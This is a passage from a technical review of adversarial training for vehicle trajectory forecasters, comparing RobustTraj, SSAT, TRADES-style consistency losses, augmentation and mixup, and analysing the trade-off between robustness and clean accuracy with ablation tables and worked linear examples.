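They also measured the effect with a separate classifier, a small convolutional network that recognises MNIST digits with 99% accuracy. For each of the 10,000 test images, the CVAE generated ten completions from the top-left quadrant. The score is the classifier's average confidence that a completion shows the same digit as the original image. A model that ignored the quadrant would score around 10%, since there are ten digits. A perfect model would still score below 100%, because the quadrant alone doesn't always identify the digit.

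The score fell as either kind of noise increased, and adversarial noise did more damage. The completions became nearly independent of the quadrant under salt-and-pepper noise at a high level, p = 0.9, and under adversarial noise with a bound of only 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white on the usual scale.

These two collapses probably have different causes. If p is the share of pixels replaced, noise at p = 0.9 leaves about 20 of the quadrant's 196 pixels intact and nothing indicates which ones, so it is reasonable for a model to ignore the condition. A brightness change of 0.1 leaves a white stroke on a black background clearly visible, so lost information probably doesn't explain that collapse.

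Experiments with image classifiers support this. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes digit classifiers trained to withstand perturbations of up to 0.1. (This is not the Zhang who attacked trajectory forecasters.) The classifiers recognised over 99% of clean digits and between 91% and 96% of altered ones. So adversarial noise of this size doesn't destroy the information in a digit, at least when the network receives the whole image. But a classifier can get its answer only from the image, whereas a CVAE in training can also get it from Z.

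### How noise shifts a model towards the latent variable

The better-known failure of CVAEs is the opposite, posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores Z and uses only the condition. In *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when this happens in a linear CVAE. The stronger the correlation between condition and output, the more components of the latent variable collapse. Collapse is complete when the two are identical and smallest when they are independent. This result also describes how noise in the condition, by weakening this correlation, leads a model to use Z more.

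With one number for each quantity, the decoder outputs u₁z + u₂x. If z has a standard normal prior, the optimal weights are

$$u_2 = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}, \qquad u_1 = \sqrt{\max\big(0,\; \sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2) - \tau\big)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between x and y, σ_x and σ_y are their standard deviations, and τ is the weight of the KL term times the variance of the decoder's noise. The quantity σ_y²(1 − ρ²) is the part of the output's variance that the condition cannot explain. If it is smaller than τ, encoding it in z costs more than it saves, and the latent variable collapses.

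In this invented example, x and y each start with a variance of 1, their correlation starts at 0.9, and τ is 0.25. We then add random noise to x.

| Variance of the noise in x | Correlation of noisy x with y | Weight on the condition, u₂ | Weight on the latent variable, u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

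The model moves from ignoring the latent variable to ignoring the condition. But at every stage, u₂ is the weight that best predicts y from the noisy x. The linear model therefore never gives the condition less weight than the noise justifies, so it explains the collapse at p = 0.9 better than the one at a bound of 0.1. Penalizing the latent variable more heavily would not help either, because a larger τ lowers u₁ and leaves u₂ unchanged. The model would lose diversity without relying more on the condition.

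The theorem assumes a prior that doesn't depend on the condition, and the noise in the example is random rather than adversarial. But Dang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in non-linear networks too. They trained a separate CVAE on images of each of the digits 1, 7 and 9, with the bottom-left quadrant as input, and more latent components collapsed for the digits where the linear theory predicted more collapse.

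### Does a forecaster degenerate in the same way?

If a forecaster ignored the history, an attacker could change its forecasts only by displacing the last recorded position, from which they start. A 1-metre bound on each coordinate allows a displacement of up to 1.41 metres, so the attack could raise the forecaster's average error by at most that much. After naive adversarial training with a 1-metre bound, mini-AgentFormer's best-of-5 ADE was 2.78 metres on clean histories and 9.20 metres on altered ones, a difference of 6.42 metres. Training with the deterministic attack reduced the difference to 1.80 metres. Both differences exceed 1.41 metres, so neither forecaster had stopped using the history.

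Adversarially trained models may use the history less, which is consistent with their higher errors on clean data. Mini-AgentFormer had a clean ADE of 2.05 metres after ordinary training, compared with 2.61 after training with the deterministic attack at a half-metre bound and 2.55 at a 1-metre bound. But adversarial training also raises the clean error of image classifiers, which have no latent variable to rely on instead. Relying less on the history can also be the best response to a strong attack rather than a failure of training.

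Best-of-K scoring makes it harder to tell whether a forecaster uses the history, because one that loses much of that information could still get a respectable score. Suppose cars travel on a straight road at constant speeds spread evenly between 0 and 15 metres per second. A forecaster that uses the direction of travel but not the speed could always predict the same five evenly spaced speeds. The nearest would be wrong by 0.75 metres per second on average, giving a best-of-5 ADE of about 2.4 metres over six seconds. With five speeds drawn at random from the same range, the ADE would be about 4.6 metres.

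Forecasters may also degenerate less easily than the digit model. AgentFormer's prior depends on the history, so even if the decoder ignored C completely, the history could still affect the forecast by changing the distribution of Z. The KL term trains the prior to match the posterior, and the diversity term also helps because its K futures come from the prior, not the posterior. A cGAN has neither a posterior nor a prior that depends on the history, so the explanation based on the decoder's second source doesn't apply, although a noisy context encoding could still make training harder.

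The most direct test of whether a forecaster ignores the history would be to hold Z fixed, swap in another car's history and measure how much the forecasts change. Cao and colleagues report this kind of comparison only for the digit experiment.

### The two added losses

The first remedy is the feature-consistency regulariser, a penalty on the distance between the clean and the altered context encoding:

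$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\|_2$$

The second is the clean loss, the forecaster's ordinary loss on the unaltered history. Clean histories stay the same throughout training, so they give the network a fixed target while the altered ones keep changing. They are also fully informative, so the decoder can easily lower the loss by using them.

Cao and colleagues call the complete method RobustTraj. It first finds δ with the deterministic attack and then updates the weights to minimise

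$$\mathcal{L}_{total}(X+\delta,\,Y) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{total}(X,\,Y) \;+\; \beta\,\|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\|_2$$

The first two terms have equal weight, and the regulariser's strength, β, is 0.1 in the main experiments. Synthetic trajectories also augment the training data.

If the regulariser were the only loss term, the encoder could minimise it by giving every history the same encoding. The decoder would then be unable to use the history, which is the failure the regulariser is meant to prevent. The two forecasting losses discourage this, because a constant encoding makes accurate forecasts impossible unless Z supplies the missing information.

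The regulariser also does not guarantee a limit on how far a perturbation can move the encoding. For each history, it penalises the distance moved under only one perturbation, found by a two-step search that increases the forecast error. Another perturbation within the allowed size could move the encoding further.

### What each loss contributed

Cao and colleagues added the losses one at a time to a mini-AgentFormer trained with the deterministic attack. The table gives best-of-5 ADE in metres; with ordinary training, the clean error is 2.05.

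| Training loss | Clean, ε = 0.5 m | Clean, ε = 1 m | Robust, ε = 0.5 m | Robust, ε = 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on altered histories only | 2.61 | 2.55 | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| With the regulariser | 2.29 | 2.31 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| With the regulariser and the clean loss | 2.23 | 2.19 | 3.71 | 3.83 |

The regulariser mainly helps on clean histories. It removes about half of the extra clean error that adversarial training causes, 0.32 of 0.56 metres at the smaller bound and 0.24 of 0.50 at the larger one. It changes robust error by only about 0.1 metres at either bound. The clean loss has one large effect, an unexpected reduction of 0.45 metres in robust error at the 1-metre bound. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that clean data anchor the training, which is plausible because the altered histories differ most from the clean ones at the larger bound.

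The choice of attack, though, affected robustness far more than the two added losses did. Together, the losses lowered the robust error by 0.17 metres at the smaller bound and 0.52 metres at the larger, about a ninth of the gain from replacing the naive attack with the deterministic one.

The ablation doesn't include the clean loss without the regulariser, so the effect of the clean loss alone is unknown. Instability should appear as large differences between repeated runs or as an erratic training curve, but the table reports only one result per configuration and no training curves. Lower final errors are consistent with the explanation that the model had begun to ignore the history and the additions prevented this. However, a penalty that smooths the encoder could also lower the clean error by reducing overfitting, even if the model had never begun to ignore the history.

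The sweep over β uses a half-metre bound and apparently omits the clean loss, since its entry for β = 0.1 matches the regulariser's row above.

| β | Clean ADE (m) | Robust ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no regulariser) | 2.61 | 3.88 |
| 0.01 | 2.19 | 3.91 |
| 0.1 | 2.29 | 3.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 3.78 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 3.79 |

The clean error rises steadily as β increases from 0.01, as would be expected if a stronger penalty makes the encodings of different histories more alike. The robust error falls slightly between 0.01 and 0.1 and then stays flat, with values differing by at most 0.04 metres. Raising β above 0.1 therefore increases the clean error without improving robustness.

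The change from no regulariser to a weight of 0.01 doesn't fit this pattern. The clean error drops by 0.42 metres, the largest change in the table, while the robust error barely changes. Cao and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps even a tiny penalty stops the encoder from greatly magnifying perturbations, and a larger one only flattens the encodings. The run without a regulariser may also have been unusually bad, in which case the ablation exaggerates the regulariser's benefit too. Repeating the runs a few times and testing some weights between 0 and 0.01 would distinguish the two explanations.

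### TRADES and the missing class labels

Image classification has a well-known method built on the same idea. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits a classifier's robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unaltered images that it gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation changes the answer. The training loss has a term for each:

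$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(g(X),\,Y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(g(X),\,g(X+\delta))\Big]$$

Here g is the whole classifier, Y is the class label, and 1/λ serves the same role as β. The second term compares the classifier's outputs on the altered and clean images and does not use the label.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, say that TRADES and data augmentation "either are inapplicable or have poor performance" in trajectory prediction. They say this is because this kind of regression has no class labels and is more sensitive to errors in augmented data. They tested two kinds of augmentation, but their comparison of defences doesn't include TRADES.

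TRADES as published can't be applied directly to a forecaster, because it compares class probabilities and a forecaster has none. But Zhang, Xing and colleagues point out that its consistency term can be computed on unlabelled images, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version of the loss that does so. For a forecaster, one would only have to replace the comparison of probabilities with a distance between two forecasts, or between two context encodings as in RobustTraj. In a CVAE, the KL divergence between the priors for the clean and the altered history would also work.

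RobustTraj is even closer to adversarial logit pairing, an earlier image method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues contrast with TRADES. The loss in logit pairing also combines the error on altered images, the error on clean images, and the distance between the two outputs. Like RobustTraj, logit pairing finds the perturbation by maximising the prediction error, whereas TRADES maximises the consistency term. The main difference is that RobustTraj measures the distance at the encoder instead of at the output.

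This comparison helps explain why robust error stays flat as β varies. TRADES gets all its robustness from the consistency term, so the term's weight, 1/λ, matters a great deal. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy on altered images from 27% to 51% and lowered it on clean ones from 91% to 82%. RobustTraj already trains on altered histories with the true future as the target, so it is fairly robust even when β is zero.

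TRADES has the same trivial solution. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which the correct label alternates between narrow stripes along a line. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can make it wrong on every point by pushing each one into a neighbouring stripe. A constant classifier, which always gives the same answer, is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is lower. As the weight on consistency grows, TRADES tends towards the constant classifier.

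Consistency penalties don't guarantee stable training either. As its title indicates, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) is about unstable training and overestimated robustness in TRADES.

### Consistency in the latent variable

Researchers have also studied robustness in ordinary VAEs, which compress an image into a latent code and reconstruct it. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes attacks that alter an image so that its code changes drastically, much as the context attack alters a history. The "maximum damage" attack in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) instead maximises the distance between the reconstruction and the original image. It most resembles the deterministic attack, but works through the encoder's variance as well as its mean.

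Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, found that VAEs are harder to attack if training encourages a disentangled code, in which separate components represent separate features of the image. Disentangling the code made the reconstructions worse, but arranging the latent variables in a hierarchy restored their quality. *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) is closer to the feature-consistency regulariser. Its training objective pulls together the latent codes of an image and a noisy copy, and the paper reports better robustness without any loss of reconstruction quality.

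These results support consistency as a defence, but they aren't direct evidence about degeneration. An ordinary VAE has to reconstruct its input from the latent code alone, so its reconstructions would fail at once if the code carried no information. A CVAE, however, can ignore its condition and still have a low reconstruction error in training.

Jiao and colleagues, who cite Willetts and colleagues, brought disentanglement to trajectory prediction. They divide the latent vector into three parts. The first represents the lateral manoeuvre (straight on, left, or right), and the second represents the time headway, which is the number of seconds between a car and the one in front. The third is Gaussian and covers everything else. When the recorded scene makes the manoeuvre or headway clear, it provides a label, and training requires the encoder to recover that label from the altered history.

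This is also a form of consistency, but a constant encoding cannot satisfy it, because the labels differ from scene to scene. On the Argoverse 1 driving data, with perturbations of up to 1 metre, standard adversarial training lowered the ADE under attack from 5.17 to 3.76 metres. The divided latent vector without labels lowered it to 3.48, and adding the labels lowered it to 3.24.

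## What does robustness cost on clean data, and what lowers the cost?

Adversarial training usually makes a forecaster less accurate on unaltered histories, which are nearly all the histories it will receive. In their survey, Hagenus and colleagues describe this as a frequent result of training on perturbed data. The loss of accuracy varies widely. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, naive adversarial training raised AgentFormer's clean ADE by about a third, while their complete method, RobustTraj, raised it by only 3%. Jiao and colleagues' SSAT, which divides the latent vector into a manoeuvre, a time headway and a remainder, raised clean ADE by between 5% and 52%, depending on the data set.

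| Forecaster and data | Adversarial training | Clean ADE before (m) | Clean ADE after (m) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, nuScenes | Naive, ε = 0.5 m | 1.86 | 2.52 | 35% |
| AgentFormer, nuScenes | RobustTraj, ε = 0.5 m | 1.86 | 1.91 | 3% |
| AgentFormer, nuScenes | RobustTraj, ε = 1 m | 1.86 | 1.95 | 5% |
| Social-GAN, nuScenes | Naive, ε = 0.5 m | 4.80 | 6.43 | 34% |
| Social-GAN, nuScenes | RobustTraj, ε = 0.5 m | 4.80 | 4.95 | 3% |
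| LaneGCN, Argoverse 1 | SSAT, 1 m | 1.43 | 1.75 | 22% |
| LaneGCN, Argoverse 2 | SSAT, 1 m | 0.79 | 1.20 | 52% |
| LaneGCN, ApolloScape | SSAT, 1 m | 1.78 | 1.87 | 5% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Cao and colleagues forecast six seconds ahead and let the attack move every road user, while Jiao and colleagues forecast three seconds ahead on the Argoverse data and alter one car per scene. The SSAT figures are averages over models trained against three different attacks. On Argoverse 2, the initial error was so small that an extra 0.41 metres increases it by half.

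The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline. SSAT adds an autoencoder to LaneGCN, an existing forecaster with an ADE of 1.32 metres on Argoverse 1. The 1.43 metres measured before adversarial training probably includes the effect of the autoencoder, which Jiao and colleagues say slightly reduces accuracy by itself. Standard adversarial training, apparently applied to LaneGCN without the autoencoder, raised ADE by 0.35 metres to 1.67, compared with a rise of 0.32 metres for SSAT. Adversarial training therefore reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both cases, and the autoencoder accounts for the rest of the difference.

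RobustTraj also did better than naive adversarial training on other clean-data measures. Naive training raised mini-AgentFormer's miss rate from 33% to 45% and its off-road rate from 8% to 11%. With RobustTraj at the half-metre bound, the miss rate was 34% and the off-road rate 8%, and the final displacement error fell slightly, from 4.41 to 4.36 metres. Cao and colleagues also tested five defences that rely on smoothing, detection or adding adversarial examples to the data. These defences raised AgentFormer's clean ADE by between 9% and 30%.

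### Why robustness and accuracy conflict

An invented forecaster with one adjustable setting shows how a cost can arise. It predicts one coordinate of a car's position T steps ahead from two recorded positions, x₋₁ and x₀. The difference between them, v̂ = x₀ − x₋₁, estimates how far the car moves per step. The forecaster shrinks this estimate towards v̄, the average over all cars in the data:

$$\hat{y} = x_0 + T\,\big[\bar{v} + w(\hat{v} - \bar{v})\big]$$

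The model uses the measured velocity unchanged when w = 1, and predicts that every car continues from its last position at the average velocity when w = 0.

Suppose an attacker moves the last position forward by ε and the one before it back by ε. The measured velocity rises by 2ε, and the forecast shifts by

$$\epsilon\,(1 + 2wT)$$

For 12 steps and a bound of 0.5 metres, that is 12.5 metres at w = 1 but only 0.5 metres at w = 0. Shrinking the velocity therefore removes nearly all of the attack's effect. If the car really does keep a constant velocity v, however, shrinking adds a clean error of

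$$T\,(1-w)\,|v - \bar{v}|$$

The attacker can make the two errors point in the same direction, so the worst-case error is their sum. Increasing w changes this sum in proportion to 2ε − |v − v̄|. The average worst-case error is therefore lowest at w = 1 if the average deviation |v − v̄| is more than 2ε per step, and at w = 0, which ignores the velocity, if it is less.

If speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 15 metres per second and each step lasts half a second, the average deviation is about 1.9 metres per step. The forecaster should therefore use the velocity when the bound is 0.5 metres, which gives a threshold of 1 metre, but ignore it when the bound is 1 metre, which gives a threshold of 2 metres. In the second case, ignoring the velocity lowers the average worst-case error at the last step from 25 to 23.5 metres but raises the average clean error from zero to 22.5 metres.

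Minimising squared error makes the change less abrupt. At the 1-metre bound, the best setting is w ≈ 0.78, which gives an average clean error of 4.9 metres and a root-mean-square worst-case error of 24.8 metres, barely better than the 25.0 at w = 1. Adding the squared clean error with equal weight, as RobustTraj does with its clean loss, moves the best setting to w ≈ 0.96. The clean error falls to 1.0 metre, and the worst-case error rises only to 24.9. The robust loss is almost flat near its minimum, so including clean data in the loss can make clean predictions much more accurate with little loss of robustness.

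A forecaster with more than two recorded positions can also measure velocity over a longer stretch. If it uses the first and last of four positions, the same half-metre attack shifts the forecast by 4.5 metres instead of 12.5. On clean data, this doesn't change the forecast for a car at constant speed. But for a car braking at 2 metres per second squared, including the older positions overstates the current speed and puts the forecast 6 metres further ahead than using only the last two. Clean accuracy therefore drops only for cars that are changing speed or direction. If most cars in the data drive steadily, the average error barely rises, even though braking and turning cars are the most important ones for a planner to predict well.

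### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

The same calculation works for any linear forecaster. If the forecast is a weighted sum of the history's coordinates, with weights θⱼ (plus a constant), the worst perturbation raises the absolute error to

$$|y - \hat{y}(x)| + \epsilon \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

In the example, the weights are 1 + wT and −wT, and their absolute values add up to the factor 1 + 2wT above. Adversarial training thus acts as a penalty on large weights. It lowers accuracy on clean data by making the weights smaller than the data would justify, and more data would not remove this loss.

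Training for robustness can also raise the error on clean data when there is too little training data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) shows that this can happen in linear regression even when one predictor is perfect on both clean and perturbed inputs, and the added perturbed examples are correctly labelled. With little data, many predictors fit the training set, and the added examples can lead training to select a worse one.

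The trajectory experiments suggest that much of the increase in clean error from plain adversarial training was avoidable. The penalty in the formula grows with ε, so the unavoidable part of the increase should grow too. Yet mini-AgentFormer, trained with the deterministic attack and no added losses, had a slightly lower clean error at the 1-metre bound than at the half-metre bound. Adding the feature-consistency regulariser and the clean loss lowered both clean and robust error, which would have been impossible if the model trained without them had already made the best possible trade-off.

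### Does the recorded future still fit an altered past?

An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so an image classifier can train on it with the original label. Adversarial training for forecasters likewise pairs the altered history with the recorded future. Jiao and colleagues justify this by arguing that the perturbation is very small. But in the two-point example, a car that drove through the altered positions and kept its new velocity would end up 12.5 metres further on. The forecaster with w = 1 would predict this correctly, and adversarial training would penalise it.

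Adversarial training can raise clean error when the data contain real histories that resemble the altered ones. A car starting a lane change might drift half a metre sideways in the last two of its four recorded positions. An attack can give a car that stays in its lane the same history, so the network is trained on one history with two different futures. A generative forecaster can split its samples between the two futures, but that leaves fewer samples to cover different speeds, which can raise the best-of-K error on ordinary scenes.

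Whether the recorded future is the wrong target depends on what the perturbation represents. If a faulty or manipulated sensor reports the wrong positions, the car's real path hasn't changed and the recorded future is correct. If a hostile driver follows the altered path, the future has to start from the position and speed at which that path ends. *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), a platform for comparing forecasters, deals with this in testing by altering a car's control inputs and limiting how far its altered future can depart from the recorded one. In training, this limit would exclude the worst mismatches between past and future, but it would also leave fewer perturbations available to the attack.

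Yi, Lai and Li (2026) make a related argument about image classifiers in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*. They picture realistic images as a curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation has a tangential part, which runs along the surface, and a normal part, which leads away from it. On CIFAR-10, they measured an average angle of 74 degrees between perturbations and the surface, so the perturbations mostly led away from it. They argue that training on images moved off the surface in this way distorts the classifier's decision boundary and lowers its clean accuracy.

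Their method, TART, estimates the surface with an autoencoder. In each batch, it trains on the altered images for the half of the examples whose alterations have the larger tangential parts, and on the original images for the other half. They report higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, and training takes 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training. Some of the accuracy gain may come from using clean images for half of every batch.

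For a car's history, the set of paths that a car can drive corresponds to the surface of realistic images, and it can be described with physics instead of an autoencoder. But Yi and colleagues' rule may not carry over, because a small step along the image surface normally leaves the label unchanged, whereas a small drivable change to a path can be the start of a real manoeuvre. The recorded future is therefore most likely to be wrong for the perturbations that TART would keep.

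### Overfitting to the attack

Adversarial training can also overfit, so that error on altered training examples keeps falling while error on altered test examples starts to rise. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), and Cao and colleagues cite it as their reason for adding artificial training data.

There is some evidence of overfitting in trajectory prediction. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the SSAT work, used a training set of 10,000 altered scenes and reports that models trained on any of the three attacks had overfitted after 8,000. If training went through the scenes only once, the models can't have memorised them by repetition. They may instead have lost some of what they had learned from clean data,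 because SSAT updates the weights only on altered histories, and only when the resulting error exceeds a threshold. RobustTraj's loss includes the clean history at every step, which may be one reason it loses less accuracy on clean data.

### Artificial scenes from a bicycle model

Cao and colleagues generate their extra scenes with a kinematic bicycle model, a simple description of a car's motion that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. The model tracks position (x, y), heading ψ, speed v and path curvature κ. In a basic form, each time step of length Δt updates them as follows:

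$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\cos\psi_t\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t\sin\psi_t\,\Delta t$$

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + v_t\kappa_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \kappa_{t+1} = \kappa_t + \dot{\kappa}_t\,\Delta t$$

The algorithm can change only the acceleration a and the rate of change of curvature κ̇, which correspond roughly to the pedals and the steering wheel. It can't move a single point sideways, as the attack can. For each scene, it works as follows:

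1. For each road user, it picks a direction d at random: forward, backward, left or right.
2. It adjusts a and κ̇ to push the path in that direction while keeping it away from other road users.
3. It limits the deviation so that the path stays in its lane.

The second step minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{dyn} = (X - X_{aug})\cdot d \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{n-1}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\|X_{aug} - X_i\| + 1}$$

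where X is the recorded path, X_aug the generated one, and the Xᵢ are the paths of the other n − 1 road users. The first term falls as the generated path moves in direction d. In the second, which γ weights, a neighbour contributes 1 at zero distance, 0.5 at 1 metre and 0.09 at 10 metres, so it mainly prevents near-collisions. Neither term depends on the forecaster, so the artificial scenes add variety without targeting its weaknesses. If the algorithm generates the future together with the history, the two also fit each other, unlike the pairs in adversarial training.

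Adding these scenes lowered mini-AgentFormer's clean ADE from 2.23 to 2.14 metres at the half-metre bound and from 2.19 to 2.11 metres at the 1-metre bound. Ordinary training gave 2.05 metres, so the scenes removed half or slightly more of the remaining increase in clean error. Robust error changed by no more than 0.02 metres.

However, the 2.05 comes from ordinary training without the artificial scenes, and there is no result for ordinary training with them. The scenes might have improved that model as well. If they had lowered its clean error by the same 0.09 metres, to 1.96, RobustTraj's clean error at the half-metre bound would be 9% higher than the ordinary model's instead of 4%. The artificial data would then have improved the forecaster without reducing the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

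The gain is also small compared with the likely noise. Two of the smoothing defences that Cao and colleagues tested apparently don't depend on the perturbation bound, so their clean errors should be the same at both bounds. For mini-AgentFormer, the errors differ by 0.07 metres for one defence and 0.10 metres for the other. A gain of 0.08 or 0.09 metres could therefore be due to chance, although its appearance at both bounds makes this less likely.

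### Augmentation that makes things worse

Other kinds of artificial data raised the error on clean data. Jiao and colleagues tested two of them as defences without adversarial training. The heuristic version randomly perturbs the histories, within the attack's limit on deviation. The data-driven version encodes a real history into a latent vector, adds Gaussian noise, and decodes the result into a new history.

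| Training | Argoverse 1, clean ADE (m) | Argoverse 2, clean ADE (m) | ApolloScape, clean ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.43 | 0.79 | 1.78 |
| Heuristic augmentation | 1.54 | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| Data-driven augmentation | 2.50 | 1.99 | 2.24 |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.67 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| SSAT | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.87 |
| SSAT with mixup | 1.64 | 1.07 | 1.86 |

Data-driven augmentation more than doubled the clean error on Argoverse 2, and on all three data sets it raised the clean error more than any form of adversarial training did. The 2022 preprint explains that a generated history has to match the recorded future and the road precisely, whereas a classifier can be trained on less precise examples. If the history gets the car's speed slightly wrong and is paired with the original future, the forecaster learns a false relationship between history and future.

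This may also explain why the bicycle model did better, since its paths are smooth and stay in their lanes. But the two studies used different forecasters and data, and RobustTraj combines its artificial scenes with adversarial training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In the ApolloScape column, random perturbations raised the clean error more than adversarial ones did, to 2.01 metres compared with 1.87. The increase evidently depends on more than how harmful the perturbations are. How often the forecaster trains on them, and whether it was first trained on clean data, could matter just as much.

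### Mixup

Mixup, originally a method for image classifiers, trains a network on weighted averages of two examples and their labels, which encourages its output to change smoothly between them. Jiao and colleagues use it to combine altered and clean scenes, giving the altered scenes twice the weight.

Mixup made SSAT more accurate on clean data but less robust. On Argoverse 1, it lowered clean ADE from 1.75 to 1.64 metres and raised ADE under attack from 3.51 to 3.73 metres. On Argoverse 2, it lowered clean ADE by 0.13 metres and raised ADE under attack by 0.66 metres. On ApolloScape, clean ADE fell by only 0.01 metres, while ADE under attack rose by 0.27 metres.

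If mixup averages the clean and altered versions of the same history, the result is simply a smaller perturbation:

$$\lambda(X + \delta) + (1-\lambda)X = X + \lambda\delta$$

Setting λ = 2/3 reduces a 1-metre attack to 67 centimetres and keeps the same recorded future as its target, so training with a smaller bound would have much the same effect.

Mixup is still useful for comparing methods because it gives SSAT nearly the same clean error as standard adversarial training. With mixup, SSAT had a lower ADE under attack than standard adversarial training on all three data sets, by 0.06, 0.34 and 0.51 metres. This is stronger evidence for SSAT than a comparison in which it is more robust but less accurate on clean data.

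### Would more data help?

A larger and more varied data set should reduce the part of the loss in clean accuracy that comes from having too few examples. The nearest evidence is from Schumann and colleagues, who used their STEP platform to study forecasters without adversarial training. They trained each one on Argoverse 2 (a large data set recorded mostly in the United States), on rounD (a smaller one from German roundabouts), or on Argoverse 2 and then briefly on rounD. They tested all of them on rounD scenes. The table gives best-of-6 ADE in metres, first on clean histories and then under a 1-metre attack on the named forecaster.

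| Forecaster | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then rounD | rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 3.21 → 8.33 | 1.27 → 9.64 | 1.36 → 10.23 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 → 9.30 | 1.88 → 12.28 | 1.65 → 14.49 |
| ADAPT | 3.06 → 3.61 | 1.82 → 2.36 | 1.74 → 2.32 |

The attack raised the error less in models trained only on Argoverse 2, and Schumann and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and diversity may explain this. But those models were much less accurate on clean roundabout scenes, so they had less accuracy to lose. They also had an easier test, because the researchers computed the attacks against the versions trained only on rounD.

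The models trained on both data sets allow a fairer comparison, since their clean errors are close to those of the rounD-only models. Under attack, the additional data lowered Wayformer's error by 0.6 metres and AutoBot's by 2.2 metres, but made no difference to ADAPT's. Wayformer and AutoBot still had errors of around 10 metres or more.

Even these differences may have little to do with the attack. A perturbation of at most 25 centimetres, computed to mislead ADAPT, raised the rounD-only Wayformer's error to 10.21 metres, almost exactly as much as a 1-metre perturbation computed to mislead Wayformer. The cause may be something common to all the altered histories, such as the smoothing that the attack applies to keep paths realistic. Schumann and colleagues mention this smoothing as a possible reason why some alterations made ADAPT more accurate. Testing Wayformer on histories with the smoothing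 but no attack would show whether smoothing causes the errors.

### One pair of errors or a whole curve

Clean error doesn't predict robust error. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that predict a car's own path, all with clean errors below 0.08. PGD attacks raised their final errors by different amounts, up to nearly 8 metres. A study therefore has to report both errors, but a single pair describes only one checkpoint, the network's weights at one point in a training run. Stopping at a different point can reverse the comparison between two methods.

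*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) compares its method, ARAFT, with plain adversarial training on two existing networks. Visual place recognition finds a camera's location by searching a database for the most similar picture with a known position. Every three epochs, the researchers measured how often the top search result was correct, with and without an attack, and they plotted the results as a curve. Before any experiment, they set a "clean budget" that allowed a model to lose at most 5 percentage points of clean accuracy.

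For the network SuperVLAD, ARAFT reached 47.3% accuracy under attack while losing 4.6 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training had no checkpoint within the allowed loss of clean accuracy, and it surpassed ARAFT's robustness only after losing 14.3 points. Its most robust checkpoint reached 56.1% accuracy under attack. Comparing only the most robust checkpoints would therefore have favoured plain adversarial training without showing that it lost about three times as much clean accuracy.

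ARAFT keeps its clean cost low with an anchor, a penalty on the distance between the network's encoding of an altered image and the original, frozen network's encoding of the clean one. Without this anchor, no checkpoint stayed within the budget. For a forecaster, the corresponding penalty would be

$$\|f_\theta(X+\delta) - f_0(X)\|^2$$

where f₀ is the encoder after ordinary training. This resembles RobustTraj's feature-consistency regulariser, but a constant encoding can't satisfy it, because f₀ gives different histories different encodings. It also directly discourages changes to the clean encodings, which the decoder already knows how to use.

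Too few trajectory results have been published to plot a trade-off curve. Of the five regulariser weights that Cao and colleagues tried, only 0.01 and 0.1 gave a useful trade-off, because the larger ones raised the clean error without improving robustness. If the increase in clean error were limited to 5%, RobustTraj on AgentFormer would meet the limit at both perturbation bounds. Naive adversarial training would exceed it at both bounds, and SSAT would exceed it on all three data sets, though on ApolloScape by only a tenth of a percentage point.

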